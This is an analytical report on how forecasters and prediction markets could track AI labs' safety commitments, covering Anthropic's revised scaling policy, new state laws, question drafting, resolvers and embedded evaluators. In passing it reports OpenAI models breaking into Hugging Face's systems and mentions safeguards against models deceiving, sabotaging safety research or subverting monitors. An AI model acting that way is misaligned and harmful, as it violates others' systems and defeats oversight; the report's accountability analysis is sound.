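Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that the old requirements were based on an abstract idea of what would make AI safe, with too little thought about what was achievable. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the required security in time without something like a pause of several years, which some competitors would have treated as an opportunity. He doesn't think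 Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds, because any other finding could have stopped the company's work.

GovAI's researchers at first worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They came to see the new version more favorably, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. Harsher critics argue that people supported or joined Anthropic because they believed the commitment was firm. The commitment had an escape clause, first for extreme emergencies and later for cases where a competitor moved ahead without equivalent safeguards. But GovAI agrees that Anthropic let people think the commitment was binding.

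Karnofsky's argument about distorted risk assessments is persuasive, and it was better to announce the change early than to abandon the promise when it applied. But his defense also supports the critics' view of such promises, since he writes that he does not expect any frontier company to pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. A forecaster should therefore give a low probability to a lab carrying out a long pause it promised in advance, and a high probability to the lab revising the promise first. The short pauses of 2026 are consistent with this.

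The rewrite also made Anthropic easier to monitor in one respect. It dropped a promise that outsiders could test only in a crisis and added reports that they can look for twice a year. It also introduced a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

### What the new laws change

Laws can answer the objection about voluntary disclosure by making disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). A developer can still change its framework, but must publish and explain any material change within 30 days (McGuireWoods, 2025). A developer that doesn't follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *AI at the Frontier*, 2025).

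New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish a framework and all frontier developers to publish reports on their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In Europe, a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Those duties have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to impose fines a year later.

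These laws can also give forecasters an official finding to predict, but officials may take years to produce one or may never publish it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have applied these safeguards before releasing the model. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that its wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

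Neither California nor the EU appears to have used its rules to publicly penalize a lab for breaking a framework, in this case or any other. A market on whether California will penalize OpenAI would mainly measure the attorney general's willingness to act.

Incident reports are no better as a source. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, but California concluded that the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. New York will require reports within 72 hours, but they are exempt from its public records law. Companies in the EU likewise send their safety reports to regulators.

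Forecasters should therefore favor the documents that these laws force companies to publish, rather than wait for regulators' verdicts. These documents are less useful when they are vague, because a vague framework contains little that a lab could violate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists their level of detail among the choices that California still faces. The rules may also change while a contract is open. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reported that California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill for AI "speed limits" in early December.

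### A ranking of six commitments

The table ranks six commitments by how well a forecast on each could work. The order is a judgment. A sponsor would need to check each commitment's wording as of the day the question opens.

| Rank | Commitment | Kind | What would settle it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI publishes safety results with each new frontier model | Dated publication | A system card on release day | Disputes over which versions count |
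| 2 | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months | Dated publication | The report's date | Little attention; Anthropic may revise the schedule |
| 3 | Anthropic delays its latest frontier model by six weeks | Pausing | The release date | Staff know the answer; over within weeks |
| 4 | Anthropic has a third party review its compliance each year | Internal process | A published review | The finding may stay private |
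| 5 | OpenAI deploys High-capability models only with sufficient safeguards | Conditional release | OpenAI's own judgment, or a regulator's | No independent test of "sufficient" |
| 6 | OpenAI gives 20% of the computing power it had in July 2023 to safety by July 2027 | Resources | Internal accounts | Nobody outside can check |

OpenAI's commitment to publish system cards is the first choice for forecasting because anyone can check whether the company kept it, the subject attracts interest, and the company's record makes the outcome uncertain. New York's reporting duty also supports this choice. The White House commitments were to last only until regulation covered the same issues, so OpenAI may decide that its promise has lapsed, but the state's duty will continue even if it does.

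The timing of Anthropic's Risk Reports is just as easy to verify but will interest fewer people. A market on the six-week delay would draw far more traders, but it ranks lower because a handful of people at Anthropic control the release date and a market that lasts a few weeks gives little warning.

The two lowest-ranked commitments may matter most for safety. The 20% promise could move from last place to near the top if an embedded evaluator had access to OpenAI's computing records and permission to publish a yes-or-no finding.

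## Writing a question from a commitment

Once a sponsor has chosen a commitment, someone has to turn it into a question whose resolution criteria strangers will read the same way. Copying the lab's wording rarely works, because labs leave themselves room for judgment. The Frontier Safety Roadmap that Anthropic introduced with version 3.0 of its RSP is useful for learning what goes wrong, because every goal has a target date, Anthropic stated how confident it was about several of them, and it logged twelve updates between April and October 2026.

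### Six drafting steps

The question writer first specifies which version of the commitment governs the question and saves it in an independent web archive, because labs edit their pages in place. Until 29 July 2026, the main text of Anthropic's Roadmap gave 15 September as the deadline for a security project, instead of the 30 September deadline Anthropic had set. Anthropic called the earlier date a typo and corrected it. A question copied from the main text before the correction would have closed two weeks too soon. A saved copy also helps if a lab later replaces the definitions a question relies on. Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* uses capability thresholds from the October 2024 RSP, which version 3.0 replaced, so traders now have to guess what reaching ASL-4 would involve.

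Next, the question names who has to act and what counts as the act. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic has met its goal to "publish a proposal", but not whether it has achieved "a strong majority" of its planned security improvements, another of its goals. Companies and their executives also publish in different places. Anthropic's commitment to embed outside evaluators, for example, appeared in an essay on chief executive Dario Amodei's personal website. A question about whether Anthropic will publish something should therefore state whether an essay there counts as publication by the company.

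The deadline needs a time and a time zone, because 11 p.m. on 15 December in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based, is 7 a.m. on 16 December in London. The writer also has to decide whether the act or the announcement must come before the deadline. For example, Anthropic planned to publish policy proposals by 1 July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, reported on 10 June that the company had published its framework, but Anthropic did not declare the goal met until 8 July. It therefore met the deadline only if the date of publication is the one that counts.

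Even counting days can cause a dispute. Anthropic finished an internal report on 29 March and promised a follow-up within six weeks. Six weeks after 29 March is Sunday 10 May, but Anthropic gave the deadline as 11 May.

Sources can disagree, so the criteria should rank them. For a promised publication, the document comes first, then the lab's log, then news reports. For work inside the company, a published finding by an embedded evaluator should rank above the lab's statement. A ranking is useful even when all the statements come from one company, because they can also differ. For example, Anthropic's archive of old goals lists the security project as "Completed", but in the log the company claims only to have "broadly achieved" part of it.

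The criteria also have to specify how to treat a lab's silence. Silence is enough to resolve a question about whether the lab published something it promised to publish. But it doesn't show whether the lab did promised internal work, so a question about that work should stay open until the lab is next due to report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to discussing any missed Roadmap goals in its Risk Reports. The latest report is from August, so a question about a goal due on 1 January 2027 could stay open until the next one, due by about the end of February.

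Finally, the writer decides what happens if the lab revises the commitment before the deadline. If the question follows the lab's current text, the lab can avoid missing the commitment by editing it. If a revision voids the question, traders get their money back, but nobody can score their forecasts. Judging the lab by the original text avoids both problems, but a yes-or-no question then resolves the same way for a lab that openly postponed its work and one that silently missed the deadline.

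### How yes-or-no questions would have fared

It would have been easy to write a forecasting question about the jailbreak-finding goal that Anthropic completed on 6 October. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company compared its automated system with participants in its bug bounty program on eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairings and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounty program.

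A yes-or-no question would have resolved Yes almost three months early. A strict resolver might have objected that Anthropic tested its filters only against biological weapons, although the goal also covered chemical weapons. Anthropic announced the result 13 days after completing the work, which would have given its staff time to bet on an outcome they already knew.

The security project would have made a much worse question. On 2 April, Anthropic promised to complete its first phase by 15 May. That phase was an inventory of what the company would need to run its key work under extreme security, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September, explaining that it wanted to put the resources into broader security improvements that would do more for safety. A question with the original deadline would have resolved No, just as it would have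 if Anthropic had forgotten about the project.

The resolution of a second question, using the new date, would have depended on how much of the goal it quoted. In October, Anthropic reported that it had made the inventory and built prototypes but had not focused on the physical security controls that were part of the wider project. The question would probably have resolved Yes if it asked only about the inventory and No if it asked about the whole project as Anthropic had described it.

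A question about Anthropic's data retention goal, which concerns how long it keeps records of customers' use of its models, would have resolved differently depending on which sentence the writer copied. The summary of the goal promised that Anthropic would complete an internal analysis and "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on it". The details promised that it would either publish a new goal or announce that it wasn't doing so. Anthropic finished the analysis three days before its target of 1 April, and on 5 May it announced that it would not set a new goal. The question would have resolved No if based on the summary and Yes if based on the details. The details should govern because they are more specific.

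The goal on Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, set a single deadline of 1 October for several promises. Anthropic would keep the public text up to date, check a sample of its training data against that text, and thoroughly test its own arguments that its models are safe. The deadline passed without a verdict, and Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October.

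Anthropic reported that it had kept the text up to date but had tested its safety arguments less extensively than intended. It had also stopped running the training-data check routinely, because existing reviews were already catching everything the check found. That may be a sensible use of staff time, but on a yes-or-no question the resolver would have had to choose No, even though Anthropic had largely met the goal. A separate question for each promise would have been better.

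Anthropic's statements of confidence give forecasters a starting point but are hard to score. The company was "highly confident" that it would finish the data retention report, and it did. It was only moderately confident about the jailbreak goal, which it completed early. For the Constitution goal, it had high confidence in the parts of its alignment assessments that did not involve interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The testing that fell short was one of those parts, although Anthropic had warned that more work was needed. Since "moderate" could mean 50% or 75%, nobody can calculate a Brier score from these statements. A lab that wanted outsiders to judge its forecasts could publish percentages.

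### Five outcomes instead of two

Five outcomes would describe these cases better than two. The resolver reads the original text and chooses the first outcome on this list that fits.

1. Kept: the lab did what it promised by the original deadline, even if it revised the promise in the meantime.
2. Revised before the deadline: the lab publicly withdrew, postponed or weakened the part that it then failed to carry out.
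3. Kept late: the lab did what it promised within 30 days after the deadline.
4. Missed: the evidence shows that the lab did not do it in that time. For a promised publication, silence is enough.
5. Cannot be determined: the evidence does not settle the matter by the date on which the question closes.

The order matters because a lab that postponed its work and then finished soon after the original deadline would otherwise fit two outcomes. The second rule also prevents a minor edit from deciding the question. In July, Anthropic changed the rule on when it must update the public Constitution, but it fell short on a different part of the goal.

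The table applies these rules to the four goals. It relies on Anthropic's own account of its internal work. A sponsor who required outside evidence would have to mark several of the goals "cannot be determined".

| Goal | Target date | Yes-or-no answer | Outcome under the five rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty program does | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Kept |
| Security project, first phase | 15 May 2026 | No | Revised before the deadline |
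| Security project, first phase, new date | 30 September 2026 | Yes for the inventory, No for the whole project | Kept for the inventory |
| Data retention report and follow-up | 1 April and 11 May 2026 | Yes or No, depending on the sentence | Kept |
| Constitution goal as a whole | 1 October 2026 | No | Missed |

The main argument for five outcomes is that they call for different responses. Suppose forecasters give each of two pledges a 60% chance of being kept. A yes-or-no market would price both at 60 cents, without showing why either might not be kept. If most of the remaining 40% for the first pledge is the chance of a revision, a journalist or regulator could ask the lab now whether it plans to change the text. If most of the 40% for the second is the chance of a miss, it would make more sense to ask how the work is going.

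Yes-or-no scoring also hides differences in skill. Suppose two forecasters each gave Anthropic a 60% chance of finishing the first phase of its security project by 15 May. The first gave a 30% chance of a revision and a 10% chance of a miss, and the second gave 10% and 30%. On a yes-or-no question, both get a Brier score of (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. On a question with several outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared differences for all of them. Because Anthropic revised the date, the first forecaster scores 0.6² + (0.3 − 1)² + 0.1² = 0.86, and the second scores 0.6² + (0.1 − 1)² + 0.3² = 1.26, which is worse.

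This drawback is greatest in a market, where five outcomes need five contracts. The prices should add up to $1, because exactly one contract will pay $1. If they add up to $1.10, a trader can sell one of each, collect $1.10 and pay out only $1, but few people will bother when hardly any money is at stake. Manifold's question on when Anthropic will reach ASL-4 has similarly inconsistent prices. It has a separate price for each half-year and only five traders, who gave a 50% chance that it would happen before the first half of 2028 and a 48% chance that it would happen before the second half. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens before the first half of a year also happens before the second.

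More outcomes also create more boundaries to argue about, such as whether a change weakens a promise or only clarifies it. A lab might prefer "cannot be determined" to "missed", which would give it a reason to withhold information. A sponsor can reduce that incentive by publishing how often each lab's commitments resolve as "cannot be determined".

These drawbacks are acceptable for a forecasting panel, whose members can easily divide 100% among five outcomes. A market with little trading should instead offer one contract on whether the lab will keep its promise by the original deadline, and a panel should estimate the probabilities of the other four outcomes. Either way, the resolver should record which of the five outcomes occurred, because a yes-or-no record would omit the reason for a No. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no result can later count those four outcomes as a No.

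### A full question on an open goal

On 19 October 2026, Anthropic added a goal to publish a policy proposal by 15 December on how governments can support embedded evaluators. The proposal has to cover how to fund the evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence. When Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September, it acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for evaluators' access or reporting and no settled system for funding them. The goal was still open in late November, and Anthropic does not appear to have published the proposal by 5 December.

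| Part | Text of the question |
|---|---|
| Question | What will happen to Anthropic's goal of publishing a policy proposal on embedded third-party evaluators by 15 December 2026? |
| Governing text | The goal as Anthropic set it on the Frontier Safety Roadmap on 19 October 2026. The sponsor links to an archived copy. Later edits do not change the question. |
| Actor and act | Anthropic publishes a document that recommends what governments should do to support deeper access for independent evaluators. The document makes at least one recommendation on each of three subjects: funding, access and independence. |
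| What does not count | Anything published before 19 October 2026; a summary of an unpublished proposal; an essay on an executive's personal website, unless Anthropic identifies it on the Roadmap as the proposal. |
| Deadline | 11:59 p.m. in San Francisco on 15 December 2026. The date of publication counts, even if Anthropic declares the goal met later. |
| Sources, in order | The document and its archived copies; the Roadmap's log of updates; Anthropic's next Risk Report; news reports. If Anthropic declares the goal met but no qualifying document is public, the document's absence decides. |
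| Silence | If no qualifying document is public by the deadline, Anthropic has not kept the goal on time. |
| Revision | A revision counts if Anthropic announces it before the deadline and it postpones the proposal, drops one of the three subjects or withdraws the goal. A change of title does not count. |
| Outcomes | Kept; revised before the deadline; kept late (by 11:59 p.m. in San Francisco on 14 January 2027); missed; cannot be determined. The resolver takes the first that fits. |
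| Cannot be determined | Only if a document exists but the resolver cannot establish when Anthropic published it or what it contained on that date. |
| Closing date | 31 January 2027. |

Without the exclusion of older documents, someone could argue that Anthropic had met the goal before setting it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) came out on 15 October, four days before the company set the goal, and it sets out Anthropic's approach to evaluators, including the need for expertise and independence. The requirement of one recommendation on each subject is deliberately low because a resolver can count recommendations, but would have to judge whether a proposal is "serious" or "detailed".

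A sponsor who opened this question in December would get only a few days of warning, so the best time to open it was the day Anthropic set the goal. Anthropic has longer, until 15 January 2027, to meet another goal, which is to publish either a policy framework on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. Since either document would meet the goal, Anthropic is very likely to keep it, and a yes-or-no forecast would provide little information. The question should split "kept" into two outcomes, one for a framework and one for an explanation.

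### When a lab says it has crossed a threshold

Questions about capability thresholds are harder to write, because a lab can apply stronger safeguards without finding that a model needs them. This happened with Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*. The market's creator took the definition from Anthropic's original 2023 RSP, where ASL-3 referred to AI systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomous capabilities. In October 2024, Anthropic redefined ASLs as sets of safeguards, so strictly speaking no model could "be" ASL-3 any more, but the market stayed open with the old wording.

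When Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold. One trader quoted this and objected that the market was about a model's capabilities, not its safeguards. Someone else replied that if Anthropic had to use ASL-3 precautions, the model was ASL-3. The market resolved Yes on 23 May.

The rules permitted this, because the creator had promised only to use their "best judgment" and give large weight to Anthropic's statements. Yes was also defensible because the creator had interpreted "low-level autonomous capabilities" as enough ability to tempt reasonable people to give a model real tasks to do on its own, and many programmers were doing so by then. But anyone who traded on whether Anthropic would find its model dangerous lost money for reasons unrelated to that forecast. Two separate questions would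 have avoided the dispute. A question on whether Anthropic would release a model with ASL-3 safeguards would have resolved Yes in May, while a question on whether Anthropic would state that a released model had passed the threshold would have stayed open.

Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research and development (AI R&D) is even harder to write a question about. Under version 3.4 of the RSP, the threshold is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI. For the second condition, it must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

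Anthropic gives an example of what it means for progress to double. Suppose more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 each year. Two normal years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled if effective scale grows 81-fold in one year.

Anthropic has reworded this threshold, which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize", twice since February 2026. In April it clarified that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet the threshold. In July it added that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. A question that linked to "the current RSP" would have changed meaning both times.

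In November, Anthropic made two statements about the threshold that would have left a carelessly worded question without a clear answer. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its stock market listing, it stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

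If a question had asked whether Anthropic would announce in 2026 that it had met the AI R&D threshold, the investor filing would have resolved it as Yes. The filing would not have been enough if the question had required a model to meet the threshold, or if it had accepted only announcements in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where Zinner found none two days later. Few question writers would have thought to include a securities filing among the sources for a question about a safety policy.

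The distinction between company and model may also affect whether Anthropic must get an external review. The RSP requires one when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI R&D threshold. A finding about the company's future progress does not clearly trigger this requirement.

A question about whether Anthropic has actually crossed the threshold would be no easier to resolve. In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. The evaluator METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. If people with access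 to the private data are this uncertain, a resolver without it could not settle the question. The question should therefore be about what Anthropic or METR will publicly conclude.

FutureSearch forecast the question *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, which has a deadline of 21 May 2027. It resolves Yes if Anthropic formally states that a model crosses one of the company's next thresholds (for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI R&D), or if the company activates "equivalent next-tier safeguards". FutureSearch decided that the November filing did not count because it named no model, and gave a 78% chance of Yes. It thought Anthropic would most likely qualify by describing new safeguards in a Risk Report due around February 2027.

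It is unclear which safeguards would count as "equivalent". Anthropic has stopped publishing fixed lists of safeguards for future capability levels because it found them too rigid. FutureSearch treats Anthropic's security projects, monitoring of internal AI development, alignment assessments and improved red-teaming (attempts to break its own safeguards) as candidates. But Anthropic had already reported progress on several of these by October, so a generous resolver could argue that it had activated some of them before making any finding about a model. The question's wording also leaves unclear whether a pause, such as Anthropic's six-week delay of its latest model, counts as a safeguard.

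FutureSearch names "strict semantic ambiguity" as a main risk to its forecast. The 78% is therefore partly a prediction of how Anthropic will word its next report, and a regulator could not read it as the probability that Anthropic's safeguards will match its models' abilities. Narrower questions would be more useful. One is whether Anthropic will state, in a system card, Risk Report or securities filing, that a named model has crossed the AI R&D threshold. Another is whether it will declare that it has met its goal, due on 1 January 2027, for monitoring internal AI development.

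## Deciding whether a commitment was kept

A prediction market can pay only on what the resolver finds out, however carefully the question is written. The price of a breach contract is therefore the probability that a breach will come to light, which can be far lower than the probability of a breach. Suppose a lab has a 30% chance of skipping a test it promised to run, and outsiders have a 20% chance of learning about a skipped test before the contract's deadline. A contract that pays $1 for a breach would then pay in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of cases, so its fair price is 6 cents.

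Very different labs can have the same price. If a more open lab has only a 10% chance of skipping the test, but outsiders would discover a breach 60% of the time, its fair price is also 6 cents. If the first lab let in inspectors who catch 80% of breaches, its price would rise from 6 to 24 cents without any change in its conduct, so a regulator who ranked labs by price would be punishing it for becoming more open.

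A No resolution is weak evidence too. Of every 100 such contracts on the secretive lab, 94 resolve No, and in 24 of those the lab skipped the test. A No therefore lowers the probability of a breach only from 30% to about 26%. In principle, a reader can estimate the probability of a breach by dividing the contract's price by the chance of discovery, but nobody knows that chance precisely. A price of 6 cents implies a 60% chance of a breach if the discovery rate is 10%, but only a 20% chance if the rate is 30%.

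Resolvers can also find breaches that never happened. If the resolver makes this mistake in 2% of the cases where the lab ran its test, the fair price rises by 0.7 × 0.02 = 1.4 cents, and almost a fifth of all payouts go to people who bet on a breach that didn't occur.

### Who could decide

The choice of resolver affects how many breaches are found and how many of the findings are wrong. The table compares six candidates, based on judgments about typical cases.

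| Resolver | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Cost to the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question's author | Public evidence | May have a bet on the question | Hours | None |
| Platform staff | Public evidence | The platform may earn money from trading | Days | Low |
| UMA token holders (Polymarket) | Public evidence | Voters may have bets on the question | Hours, or about a week after a dispute | Low |
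| A named expert council | Public evidence and whatever the lab agrees to show | Depends on who appoints and pays the members | Weeks | Members' fees |
| A regulator | Can demand documents | Independent of traders, exposed to politics | Years, or never | None |
| An embedded evaluator | Internal evidence within an agreed scope | The lab grants the access | Months | High |

Market authors, platform staff and token holders can all check whether a lab published a system card, but not whether it ran an internal test. Authors are the least predictable of the three because traders depend on one person's judgment, as they did in Manifold's ASL-3 market. A regulator could discover more but may never announce a finding, as California's silence on the complaint against OpenAI shows.

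A council is better suited to questions of interpretation. Before trading opens, the sponsor could appoint three people who know the subject, have no ties to the lab and agree not to trade. They would publish their reasons so that people writing later questions could learn from them. If each member charged $200 an hour and spent four hours on a case, a decision would cost $2,400. That is about half the total trading that one tracker had recorded for Kalshi's AI pause market by June 2026, so it makes sense to call on a council only when someone disputes a decision made by a simpler process.

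### How a dispute works on Polymarket

Polymarket leaves most of its disputed outcomes to people who own a cryptocurrency token called UMA. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. After the event, an approved account proposes an outcome and deposits a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by depositing an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposal stands and Polymarket pays the winners.
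3. After a first dispute, the system discards the proposal and asks for a new one. If someone disputes that one as well, the question goes to the token holders.
4. The token holders debate the evidence and then vote in secret, revealing their votes only when voting has ended. A person with more tokens at stake has more votes.
5. Whichever of the proposer and the disputer was right, according to the vote, gets the bond back with part of the other's. Voters in the majority earn a reward, and those in the minority lose a little of their stake.

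Voters earn money by agreeing with other voters, whether or not they are right. The system works if the truth is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on and nobody owns enough tokens to change the result.

A vote in March 2025 cast doubt on both conditions. People had traded about $7 million on Polymarket over whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The token holders voted Yes although the two governments had not reached an agreement, and one holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes through several accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that its users had not expected the outcome, but refused to give refunds.

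Vague wording can cause disputes even when no large holder interferes. In June 2026, a $345 million contract on an Iran peace deal was stuck in a dispute over whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Labs' pledges contain many similarly vague terms, such as "sufficient" safeguards and "significant" progress.

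A market on a lab's pledge would probably have the opposite problem, too few people who care. If traders have bet only $5,000 in total, hardly anyone has enough at stake to risk $750 challenging a wrong proposal, so the mistake stands.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

An embedded evaluator can see evidence that other resolvers have to guess at. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it said that embedded evaluators can verify whether a company is keeping its safety commitments. But what these evaluators can tell the public depends on their agreements with the labs.

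Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR employees equipment, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it also decides whether something belongs in one of them.

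In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Their access is narrower and varies by assessor. The table lists the terms of three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people; Anthropic has pledged ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
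| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved employees | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within set categories | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
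| Other limits on publishing | – | Nothing based on talks with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| May explain how restrictions affected its conclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also give the company time to fix problems they find before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit if they read about it before it was fixed. But a contract that depends on an assessor's report needs a closing date that allows for the delay, and its criteria should state that a breach still counts even if the lab has repaired it by the time the report appears.

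Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and list the kinds of important evidence it was unable to discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published earlier in the year and covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

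A resolver can settle a bet without the evidence, as long as the evaluator publishes a yes or no. However, traders who lost money could not check the finding and would have to trust the evaluator.

The limits at OpenAI are more serious. Transluce could discover that OpenAI broke a promise about an internal model and be unable to publish the finding. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A market could pay on such a finding only if the committee made it public. Apollo's rule about employees creates a similar gap, because Apollo would not publish a worker's account of a skipped test if OpenAI declined to confirm it and Apollo found no other proof. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined, which would give traders some evidence but not enough to settle the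 market.

### Whether evaluators should settle bets

A dispute over evaluators' access shows how useful their published statements can be. In September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports safety researchers' complaints that the November program fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

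Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge, though it might lead to something better. A resolver with only these opinions would face a long argument, but Transluce wrote in its own announcement that its access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. For Transluce's part of the program, this nearly settles that the pledge had not been met. It does not show that OpenAI permanently broke the pledge, which had no evident deadline.

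It is doubtful whether evaluators should also act as official resolvers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to hold Anthropic to account. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The objection about authority matters less here, because a resolver needs only access to the lab and permission to publish. The objection about independence is stronger. If Anthropic can end METR's access, METR has a reason to avoid an unfavorable verdict in a borderline case, and a large market would add pressure from traders on both sides.

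Money raises the same concern. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is nevertheless paying Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client. A small nonprofit would be more likely to, which may be why Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

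Evaluators may also be unable to give a clear answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute. An evaluator inside a lab can establish whether a test took place on a given date, but there is no settled scientific way yet to establish that a model is safe. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo includes claims whose difficulty falls between these two, such as the claim that models have not attempted to subvert safeguards during internal use. Apollo plans to list the questions it could not assess, and a contract on any of those would resolve as "cannot be determined".

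It is better to have separate groups evaluate the labs and resolve the market. Evaluators with no stake in the market would publish findings on a fixed timetable as part of their ordinary work. A council would then apply the resolution criteria to those findings, and could reject any that did not answer the market's question.

### Settling a random sample

Even a well-staffed team of evaluators could not examine every pledge, but a market can work when only some are checked. A sponsor could open contracts on 50 pledges about internal conduct and pick ten at random after trading closes. Auditors would investigate those ten, and the contracts on them would pay according to what the auditors found. The sponsor would refund all trades on the other 40. This extends Abramowicz and Henderson's proposal to investigate a random tenth of a firm's disclosures.

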